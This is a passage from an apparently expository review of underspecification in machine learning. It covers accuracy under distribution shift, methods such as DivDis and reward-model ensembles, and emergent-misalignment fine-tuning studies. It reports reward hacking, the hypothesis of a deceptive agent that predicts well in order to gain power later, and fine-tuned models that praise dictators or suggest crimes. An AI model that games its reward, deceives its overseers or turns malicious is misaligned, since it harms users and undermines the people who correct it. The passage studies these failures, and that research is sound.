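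R² = 0.1² / (0.1² + 1²) = 0.01

With the same line and the same deviations from it, held-out accuracy is an excellent guide for choosing between a weak model and a strong one, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two models that differ only in their random seed.

The size of the spread leads to the same conclusion. On a line with a slope of one, a spread of 0.1 points in held-out accuracy predicts a spread of 0.1 points under shift. D'Amour and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers had a spread of 2.4 points on pixelated photographs, so nearly all of it must come from differences that held-out accuracy doesn't measure. Using the probit scale changes little, because the line would need a slope of about 27 to explain the spread at those accuracies, and every slope that Baek and colleagues report is below one.

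Miller and colleagues also see no clear contradiction between their results and those of D'Amour and colleagues. They conjecture that on shifts like CIFAR-10.1, conventionally trained models lie within one percentage point of the line. If so, two models with the same held-out accuracy could differ by up to two points under shift. They are more sceptical about the evidence from skin photographs, where tests for extra variation in four groups gave p-values of 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03. With four independent tests, chance would produce at least one value that low about 11% of the time.

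Whether accuracy under shift rises linearly with held-out accuracy depends on the test as well as the models. Saxena and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on MNLI lie on a line when tested on SNLI. But when McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, the copies' accuracy varied widely on the subject-object swaps in HANS. Accuracy on SNLI averages over many kinds of sentence, while the swaps isolate one skill that MNLI hardly tests.

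Even where the line holds, it predicts only average accuracy. Jordan describes two CIFAR-10 photographs that 36.2% and 60.7% of the networks classified correctly. If the errors were independent, 22.0% of networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. A user therefore can't tell from accuracy or the line which photographs a particular network will get right.

### Shifts that break or reverse the line

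The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' study is Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on images from a new hospital. This variation remained after averaging each type of model over ten runs, so the random seed was not its only cause.

On some datasets, held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift are negatively correlated. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) started from ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. They retrained each network's last layer many times, for one to ten passes through the data each time. Among the models built on any one network, those with higher held-out accuracy usually did slightly worse on data from the new hospital. The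 pattern was much clearer when Teney and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed models to rely on different features.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed such patterns because they compared too narrow a range of models. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the models with ten passes of retraining, the downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar held-out accuracy and very different accuracy under shift. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets without using the penalty.

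A downward slope, where models with higher held-out accuracy do worse under shift, suggests a structural failure like the one caused by surgical ink, rather than underspecification. Choosing the model with the best held-out accuracy then tends to favor the one that relies most on the misleading cue.

Mistakes in the training labels can also reverse the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which geographic region was a misleading cue, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that had memorised every label, higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy under shift. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when training on the corrupted labels stopped before the networks had memorised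 them all.

To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use features that are irrelevant to the task. This does little harm on familiar data, but a shift can move many irrelevant features at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove a result about this for linear classifiers. In a simple case, the classifier gives each of k irrelevant features a weight w. The shift moves each feature by m on average in the harmful direction, with random variation σ. If a correct answer has a score at most C above the decision threshold, and kwm is greater than C, the probability that the shift makes it wrong is at least

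1 − exp[−(kwm − C)² / (2kσ²w²)]

With w = 0.01, m = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, this is 71% for 250 irrelevant features and over 99.99% for 400. A larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels contains more mistakes to memorise, so in Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations, more data lowered accuracy under shift even as it raised held-out accuracy. But a corruption probability of 0.5 is extreme, and in their experiment with coloured digits, the correlation stayed positive when label noise was low.

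### Whether the benchmarks are the right tests

The linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift may be common partly because of how researchers choose their tests. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks don't include the shifts that would make misleading cues harmful. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which therefore labels any animal on grass a cow. Photographs of cows on sand would reveal the problem, but new photographs of cows in other pastures would not, because the cue still works there.

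The earlier paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that, for a test to be reliable, the misleading correlation should reverse or become much weaker under the shift. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift.

By this argument, a model on the line may still rely on grass. But the absence of a line doesn't prove that a benchmark is a good test, since memorised label noise can also contribute to that absence. The line is still useful to someone who expects a particular shift, such as newer satellite images, and has checked that the line holds under that shift.

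Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging can hide a reversal within a single benchmark. Suppose 80% of the shifted photographs show cows on grass and 20% show them on sand. A better model raises accuracy on the grass photographs from 85% to 91% but lowers it on the sand photographs from 40% to 30%. Overall accuracy still rises, from 76% to 78.8%.

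### Different language models, similar mistakes

Measuring agreement between models wouldn't necessarily reveal such a failure, because they could all make the same mistake, such as calling a cow on sand a camel. Language models do share mistakes, even when different companies build them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options and random errors, they would match a third of the time. The study found that errors are correlated, and more strongly for accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. Some of this correlation may reflect the questions, since better models may choose the wrong answers that are closest to being right.

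*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared how models and people read texts. Its measure of agreement was 0.056 for two models from 2024, 0.178 for two from 2026, and 0.040 among human readers. The newer models were also more often large commercial ones, so the results don't separate the effect of age from that of size. The study measured shared readings rather than shared errors.

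These two results weaken the common practice of asking several models an unfamiliar question and trusting the answer they share. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, three matching answers are weaker evidence than they would be if the models erred independently. Neither result shows how repeated runs of one pipeline behave under distribution shift.

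## Methods for ruling out unwanted solutions

Held-out accuracy poorly predicts which of several similarly accurate models will perform well under distribution shift, so developers need other ways to narrow the choice. They can add training data, train deliberately different models and pick one, screen trained models with stress tests, or combine several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

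### Adding examples on which the rules disagree

A developer who knows which two rules a model might learn can add training examples on which the rules give different answers. A model that follows the wrong rule then has a higher loss, and with enough such examples it is no longer in the near-optimal set.

Min, McCoy and colleagues tried this on the word-overlap problem in BERT in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020). They took sentences from MNLI and swapped subject and object, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They paired each sentence with its inversion and labeled the pair "neutral". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each amount.

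Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The table shows mean accuracy on the HANS pairs where the heuristics give the wrong answer, with the earlier 100 copies of BERT as the baseline.

| HANS pairs | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunction | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
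| Passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| All subsequence pairs | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| All constituent pairs | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

About 400 pairs, or 0.1% of the training data, were enough to fix the errors on subject-object swaps. A mean of 100% also implies that the 15 runs hardly differed on this template, where the original 100 runs had ranged from 0% to 66%. Accuracy also improved on relative clauses and prepositional phrases, which the new pairs did not target. Min and colleagues infer that BERT had already learned the relevant syntax in pretraining, but that fine-tuning on MNLI did too little to make the model use it. Adding passive sentences to the training data still left accuracy on them at 1%, so pretrained BERT may represent passives poorly.

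Part of the gain came from models answering "not entailment" more often. On overlap pairs where the hypothesis does follow, accuracy fell from 96% to 77% with the largest set. Averaged over both kinds of overlap pair, accuracy rose 13 points, from 62% to 75%, compared with 45 points on the misleading pairs alone. On passives, the same average fell from about 50% to 40%, which is worse than guessing.

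Other researchers changed the training procedure instead. In one method that Min and colleagues list for comparison, a second model learns the shortcut so that the main model can learn everything else. The method reached 45% on the misleading subsequence pairs and 60% on the constituent ones, but only 68% to 84% on pairs where the heuristics are right. It also requires the developer to know the shortcut in advance.

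Adding data may only change the odds that a model learns the unwanted solution, as Qin and colleagues' mixtures did in the question-forming task. In the same task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy over 80 seeds rose sharply when about 10% of the data favoured the grammatical rule, but individual models still clustered near 0% or 100%.

### Training models to disagree

Sometimes the developer doesn't know which rules fit the training data equally well. If the training photographs show cows only on grass and camels only on sand, a classifier can rely on either the animal or the background. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes DivDis, a method designed to find both rules.

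DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head has to label the training photographs correctly. The heads also make predictions on unlabelled photographs from the intended use, which include some cows on sand, and training pushes these predictions towards statistical independence. The method minimises

Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i R(f_i)

Here L(f_i) is the loss of head i on the labelled photographs. I(f_i, f_j) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled photographs, which is zero when knowing one prediction doesn't help guess the other. R(f_i) keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that no head can label every new photograph a cow. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two penalties.

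Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads use the background, they always agree, and their mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If one uses the animal and the other uses the background, they agree half the time, and their mutual information is zero. Both pairs of heads fit the labelled photographs perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the pair that uses different cues. Rewarding disagreement would be less reliable, because a head could disagree on every unlabelled photograph by reversing the background answer, and it would still depend on the background.

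The developer then labels a few photographs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most right. In this example, one labeled photograph of a cow on sand is enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of water birds and land birds. In the training photographs, the background always matched the bird. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a model handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, and an ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8%. Picking the better model in the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%, so apparently neither model was a good candidate. Each DivDis training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one.

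Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, compare models by their input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how strongly its output responds to a small change in each pixel. For each pair of models, training adds the penalty

cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x))

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles, meaning that the models respond to different changes in the image. On its own this penalty has a trivial solution, in which each model relies on a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore add another penalty that keeps the gradients close to the ways in which natural images vary, which they learn from unlabelled images.

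The method was tested on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four always indicated the same label. In each of four tests, only one picture was informative. An ordinary model used only the handwritten digit, scoring over 99% when the digit was informative and about 50% otherwise. Among eight models trained with the new penalties and then fine-tuned, the best one for each test scored 99.7% on digits, 90.9% on house numbers, 81.4% on clothing and 67.4% on vehicles. These scores are close to those of models trained directly on data from each test.

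### Why the training data cannot make the choice

The collage scores depend on already knowing which model is best for each test. The training set can't show which one that is, because each of the four pictures predicts its labels perfectly. Teney and colleagues point out that the right choice depends on the task, since a bird classifier should usually rely on shape more than colour, but the opposite could be sensible for traffic signs. To choose a model, someone has to supply labels from the new setting, inspect what each model relies on, or state a preference in advance.

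A small number of labels from the new distribution can be enough to choose among models. On the tumour images of Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues trained 12 classifiers on the internal features of one finished network. The best scored 81.6% on the test hospital, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. Accuracy on 1% of that hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. Labels from a different hospital were less useful, since the best classifier typically differed between the two unfamiliar hospitals in the dataset.

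Performance also depends on the unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, which trains models to disagree on every unlabelled example. DivDis did best when the two cues were unrelated in the unlabelled data, and D-BAT did best when they always conflicted. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the data departed from these conditions.

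In the cow example, suppose 80% of the unlabelled photographs have the usual background. A head that correctly identifies the animal and a head that relies on the background then agree on 80% of the photographs, and their mutual information is 0.19 nats. DivDis therefore penalises the pair of heads it should find. If the animal and background cues also coincide in all the unlabelled photographs, no method of this kind can separate them.

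These methods also still depend on inductive bias. Using the second-best architecture or pretraining method lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled data that made one architecture succeed and another do no better than guessing, or the reverse. Training more than two models did not meaningfully improve results in their tests, although the collages, which have four cues, clearly need more than two.

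Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, applied the idea to reward models, which are language models trained to score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. Their method, HyRe, puts 100 heads on one reward model, each combined with a fixed random network that helps to keep the heads different. Given a few labelled comparisons from a particular user or task, it weights head k by

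w_k ∝ exp(−number of comparisons that head k gets wrong)

so a head with two fewer errors than another gets 7.4 times its weight. The heads add less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

On RewardBench, a collection of such comparisons, the original 2-billion-parameter model scored 88.4%. A plain average of the heads scored 87.1%, and HyRe scored 86.5% with one labelled example per category, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. Weights chosen using the test answers scored 93.1%, so the heads seem to contain better solutions than ten examples per category can identify. HyRe did no better than the plain average on four other datasets, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Lee and colleagues suspect that no combination of the heads captured what those shifts required.

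### Selecting runs by stress test

A simpler approach is to train the same pipeline several times, stress-test each model, and keep the one that performs best. This doesn't help when every model fails, as all 100 copies of BERT did on passive sentences.

Success on one stress test may also mean little for the next. Suppose the scores on tests A and B follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. If a developer picks the run with the best score on A, its expected advantage on B is

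advantage on B = ρ × advantage on A

with both in standard deviations. The best of 20 runs is typically 1.87 standard deviations above average on A. The most closely related pair of tests in Jordan's ImageNet experiment had a correlation of 0.37, so the expected advantage on the other test would be 0.7 standard deviations. For every other pair it would be less than 0.2.

Low correlations between tests make sense if the tests involve separate ambiguities. The training data may not determine whether a network relies on colour or whether it relies on background, and each can vary by chance, independently of the other. Selecting models with one test can even favour those that do worse on another, since the copies of BERT that depended less on word overlap tended to do worse on the constituent heuristic.

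A developer could require a run to pass every test, but the number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of tests. If each run has a 50% chance of passing each of ten unrelated tests, only one in 1,024 passes them all. That many runs may be affordable for fine-tuning a small model, but not for pretraining. The Pythia developers' estimate works out at about $400,000 a seed, so 1,024 runs would cost about $400 million. Developers can more realistically use a failed stress test to decide what data to add, then check the result with a different test they have kept in reserve.

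### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can keep several models and combine their answers instead of choosing one. Averaging reduces errors that only some of the models make, and disagreement between them can be a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this in reward models. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. If r(x, y) is its score for answer y to prompt x, it predicts that people prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability

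1 / (1 + exp[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference matters. Adding any number to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes no prediction, which is another case of non-identifiability. The researchers added a small penalty that pulls scores towards zero, because otherwise the scores of different models would not be comparable.

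Developers use reward models to train a chatbot to give high-scoring answers, or to pick the best of several answers it has written. Both uses create a distribution shift, because the selected answers differ from those in the preference data. Both also favour answers that the reward model overrates, which leads to reward hacking, where the score rises without a matching improvement in quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These models had nearly equal held-out accuracy. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they didn't.

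The researchers then averaged the scores of five reward models. The table shows how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same language model, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward model used to choose | Summaries, 770 million parameters | Summaries, 3 billion | Assistant answers, 770 million | Assistant answers, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 79.2% | 85.3% | 75.9% | 77.9% |
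| Five fine-tuning seeds | 81.4% | 87.3% | 77.6% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 85.0% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more in every column. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data and might share the ensembles' errors, so the researchers also used a separate language model as judge. It also rated both kinds of ensemble above single models, but its ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly on the task of choosing assistant answers.

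Five pretraining runs cost about five times as much as one, and spending the money on a larger model might work as well. Five 770-million-parameter models did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model on summaries and slightly better on assistant answers. Pretraining the five smaller models takes about a quarter more computation if all the models are trained on the same amount of text. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models so that others don't have to repeat the expense.

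*UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need fewer computing resources, such as several heads on a shared network, small sets of added weights, or one model that averages the weights of several others. When their members share one pretraining run, these designs lack the variation between pretraining runs that helped most in the T5 experiments.

### Errors that every member shares

Even ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not stop reward hacking. After training with one of them, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models all rewarded the same habits, so averaging them didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the assistant's answers far from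 the preference data, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose each of J judges makes an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is the judge's own, independent of the rest. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

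Adding judges shrinks only the u term, which comes from their individual errors. Disagreement doesn't depend on c, the error they share, so the judges can agree closely while all of them are badly wrong. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the answer really were that much better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence or a further assumption.

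For judges with equal error variance and an average correlation ρ between their errors, J judges are worth

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's tests with real reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. Using five judges instead of one to choose among 32 answers to school maths problems raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, and no weighting scheme clearly beat the plain average. The model writing the answers was very weak, solving only 3% of the problems, so the size of the gain may not carry over to better models.

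*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a substitute reward also improves the true reward if the two are close enough on the original model's outputs. It also derives how fast an average of reward models approaches that condition. However, an error shared by all the models would remain in the average.

Judge models from different companies don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned maths from the average verdict of four models: itself and one each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Its true accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the judges' scores kept rising.

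For maths, a developer can detect this by checking the answers. Open-ended questions have no such check, and using another language model as a judge may be a poor substitute. When Afrin and Shihab compared two judges they had kept out of the ensembles, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

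## What is known about a single language model's answers to unprecedented prompts

Researchers can compare many runs of a pipeline, but someone who uses a language model usually has one finished model, which its developer pretrained once. What that person can infer about its answer to an unprecedented prompt follows in three steps:

1. The pretraining loss does not determine the answer, because the prompt has almost no weight in the average.
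2. The model still returns an answer, which depends on the pipeline's inductive bias, the random choices in that run and any later training.
3. Because the developer ran the pipeline only once, nobody has seen how much other runs' answers would vary.

A low loss alone is no reason to expect either a right or a wrong answer to an unprecedented prompt. Confidence has to come from knowledge of the inductive bias, from other training runs, or from tests of the model itself.

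### One model, one pipeline, all models

These sources of confidence support different claims.

| Claim | Direct evidence |
|---|---|
| This model answers the prompt in a certain way | Giving this model the prompt, several times |
| This pipeline usually produces models that answer that way | Separate runs of the same pipeline |
| Language models in general answer that way | Runs of many different pipelines |

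A single model's behaviour may not be typical of its training pipeline. One copy of BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps, but similar training also produced much better copies. If a pipeline produces a behaviour in only 10% of runs, a developer who trains one model still has a one in ten chance of getting it. If 95 of 100 runs handle a prompt well, a new run probably will too, but a user with one of the other five models may get bad answers to that prompt every time.

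When all the runs agree, they share a bias that may be wrong, as it was in Qin and colleagues' models trained without centre-embedded sentences. More runs can't show whether the shared answer is correct.

### What a predictor might have learned

The same training text is compatible with very different accounts of what a model has learned. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues list nine possibilities in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). A language model could be a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks a human to imitate, or a predictive model of the whole world. It could also be an agent that tries to minimise its loss, or a deceptive agent that predicts well during training only because this helps it gain power later. Any of these could continue ordinary text well. If all we know about a model is that it was trained on prediction, they write, it "could have arbitrary behavior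 off-distribution".

Hubinger and colleagues use a camera as an analogy for the whole process that turns events in the world into training data. People write, websites publish, and a developer collects and filters the pages. Even a straightforward predictor needs some representation of this process to predict well, and many representations fit the same data. One is "whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022". Another consists of many hypotheses about where the input comes from, which the model weighs again for each prompt.

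If the prompt is the opening of a news report dated 2040, one model might continue it as fiction written before 2022, and another as a forecast of what newspapers will print in 2040. No real report from 2040 can be in the training data, so the loss can't favour either reading. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model trained on text from the past will generalise to future dates.

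Hubinger and colleagues try to narrow their list of what a language model might be. They argue that a very capable model can't be just a collection of heuristics or a simulator of one author at a time, because what people write depends on the world around them. They also argue that training a model to predict is less likely to produce a deceptive agent instead of a predictor than training it for a complicated goal, such as satisfying human preferences, because prediction is a simple goal. Both arguments rely on inductive bias rather than on fit to the data. They ran no experiments, and their list describes possibilities without showing how likely each one is.

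Developers often fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. The fine-tuned model might still be a predictor, now of a particular kind of helpful author, or it might be an agent that pursues high ratings. Hubinger and colleagues consider the first account plausible but uncertain, and note that the two are hard to tell apart.

### Bad code and bad advice

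Fine-tuning experiments provide evidence about which rule training selects when two rules fit the data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. This data fits both a narrow rule, to write insecure code when someone asks for code, and a broad rule, to act maliciously towards the user. The two rules lead to different answers to questions unrelated to code.

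On such questions, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers picked the eight for interesting behaviour, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

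The questions in these experiments lie outside the fine-tuning data, so the fine-tuning loss puts no direct constraint on the answers. The answers therefore show how a model extends what it learned in fine-tuning to other inputs. But the questions are not unprecedented prompts. Some are as ordinary as "hey I feel bored", and pretraining text and earlier safety training had both shaped the model's answers to them.

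In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers with three random seeds. Models trained on wrong advice in any of the fields became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct advice did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

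Other fine-tunes have given similar results. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that, on 168 prompts outside the training data, models gave misaligned answers in 26.8% of cases after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after risky financial advice and 27.3% after advice about extreme sports. *Weird Generalization* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) describes related cases in which other narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data generalises more broadly.

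### Differences between models and seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how reliably insecure code has this effect. Using two seeds, they fine-tuned 12 open models (4 to 671 billion parameters) on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each fine-tuned model then completed neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how far the insecure-code models scored below the secure-code ones.

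| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant gap with both seeds. Three models, including Llama-3.1-70B, did so with only one seed, and the other seven did so with neither. A developer who fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B once could therefore have concluded either that insecure code is harmful or that it has no clear effect, depending on the seed.

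The seeds may differ less than this count suggests. A gap can be significant with one seed and not with another even when the two gaps are similar, and in all three inconsistent models both gaps are in the same direction. The second seed gave the larger gap in all five models. If the seeds were interchangeable, the same seed would give the larger gap in all five only about one time in sixteen. The order of the training examples might explain this, but two seeds are too few to tell.

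The training data mattered more than the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly misaligned. Medical advice is closer than code to questions about harm, so part of this result may reflect the narrow lesson in the training data rather than a broader one.

Two other studies raise doubts about the original design. In one, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%, so the expected difference did not appear and may have been reversed.

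Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, examined how easily further training reverses misalignment. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 harmless examples were enough. In Rao and colleagues' first experiments, a model trained on risky financial advice recovered after only about 40 safe examples, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared. The rule a model appears to have learned can therefore depend on features of the data unrelated to its content, such as answer length.

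### Why the broad rule can be easier to learn

If a narrow rule and a broad rule both fit the training data, something in training must favour the broad one when the model learns it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared a solution that is misaligned only in the trained field with one that is misaligned generally. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Efficiency is roughly how much the loss falls for a given change to the weights, and stability is how well a solution holds up under small disturbances. Both are properties of the solution and the optimizer, so they are examples of inductive bias.

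Zhang and colleagues looked for a better-behaved solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. They varied how the optimizer's step size changed during training, hoping to reach different minima. No run was notably better aligned than another while also having a similar or lower training loss, and misalignment generally increased as the loss fell. A narrow solution with an equally low loss may still exist.

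Stopping training earlier can reduce misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of each model during training on insecure code. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that ended up misaligned, an earlier version had already learned at least 90% of the coding task without showing significant misalignment. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues, because the earlier versions presumably had a higher loss even though they performed almost as well on the task. In medical training, no version both learned 90% of the task and behaved acceptably.

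Changing which parts of the model are trained also affects the outcome. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or flattering advice in one field and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. After a probit transform, the rates inside and outside the training field lay close to a straight line, as accuracies often do under distribution shift. Learning rate, training length and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved models along the line without changing its slope.

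Updating only the last few layers made the line less steep for unsafe advice. For models trained on medical questions and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. Suppose that in both cases 50% of medical answers and 16% of do-it-yourself answers are unsafe at first. If the medical rate then rises to 84%, the do-it-yourself rate would rise to about 36% with the steeper line and 26% with the shallower one. Two models can therefore learn the trained behaviour equally well but carry it over to a new subject to different degrees.

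The line also helps predict what a new model will do. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice, so some models depart from the pattern. When they trained OLMo-3-7B on extreme-sports advice and tested it on medical questions, its slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A prediction from other models is a useful first estimate, but it can't replace testing the new model.

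Broad misalignment may come partly from what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million components and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. One responded to text about toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers also produced broad misalignment by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers but gives it no examples to copy. They take this as a sign that the broad behaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

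Nadaf distinguishes two explanations. In the first, training on bad answers leads the model to imitate the kind of author who would write them, and that author behaves badly everywhere. In the second, training changes the weights that help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also control unrelated behaviour. To test these explanations, Nadaf took the Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning and extracted a small set of directions in its internal activity that separate reckless speakers from cautious ones. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the extracted directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

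These results favour the first explanation, since the structure existed before the harmful training. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not distinguish between the two rules. It also covered only one model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested.

### What fine-tuning inherits from pretraining

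If fine-tuning draws on structure the model already has, the model's behaviour on new inputs should depend partly on its pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced components like the toxic one back to web text. The closest matches among a million documents from an open pretraining corpus included stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. So training text can affect an answer even if it contains nothing like the prompt.

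*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models that were pretrained on different mixtures of writing about AI and then given the same further training, which included 2.15 million conversations and 150,000 safety examples. After this training, the models pretrained on more positive accounts of AI remained better aligned than the baseline.

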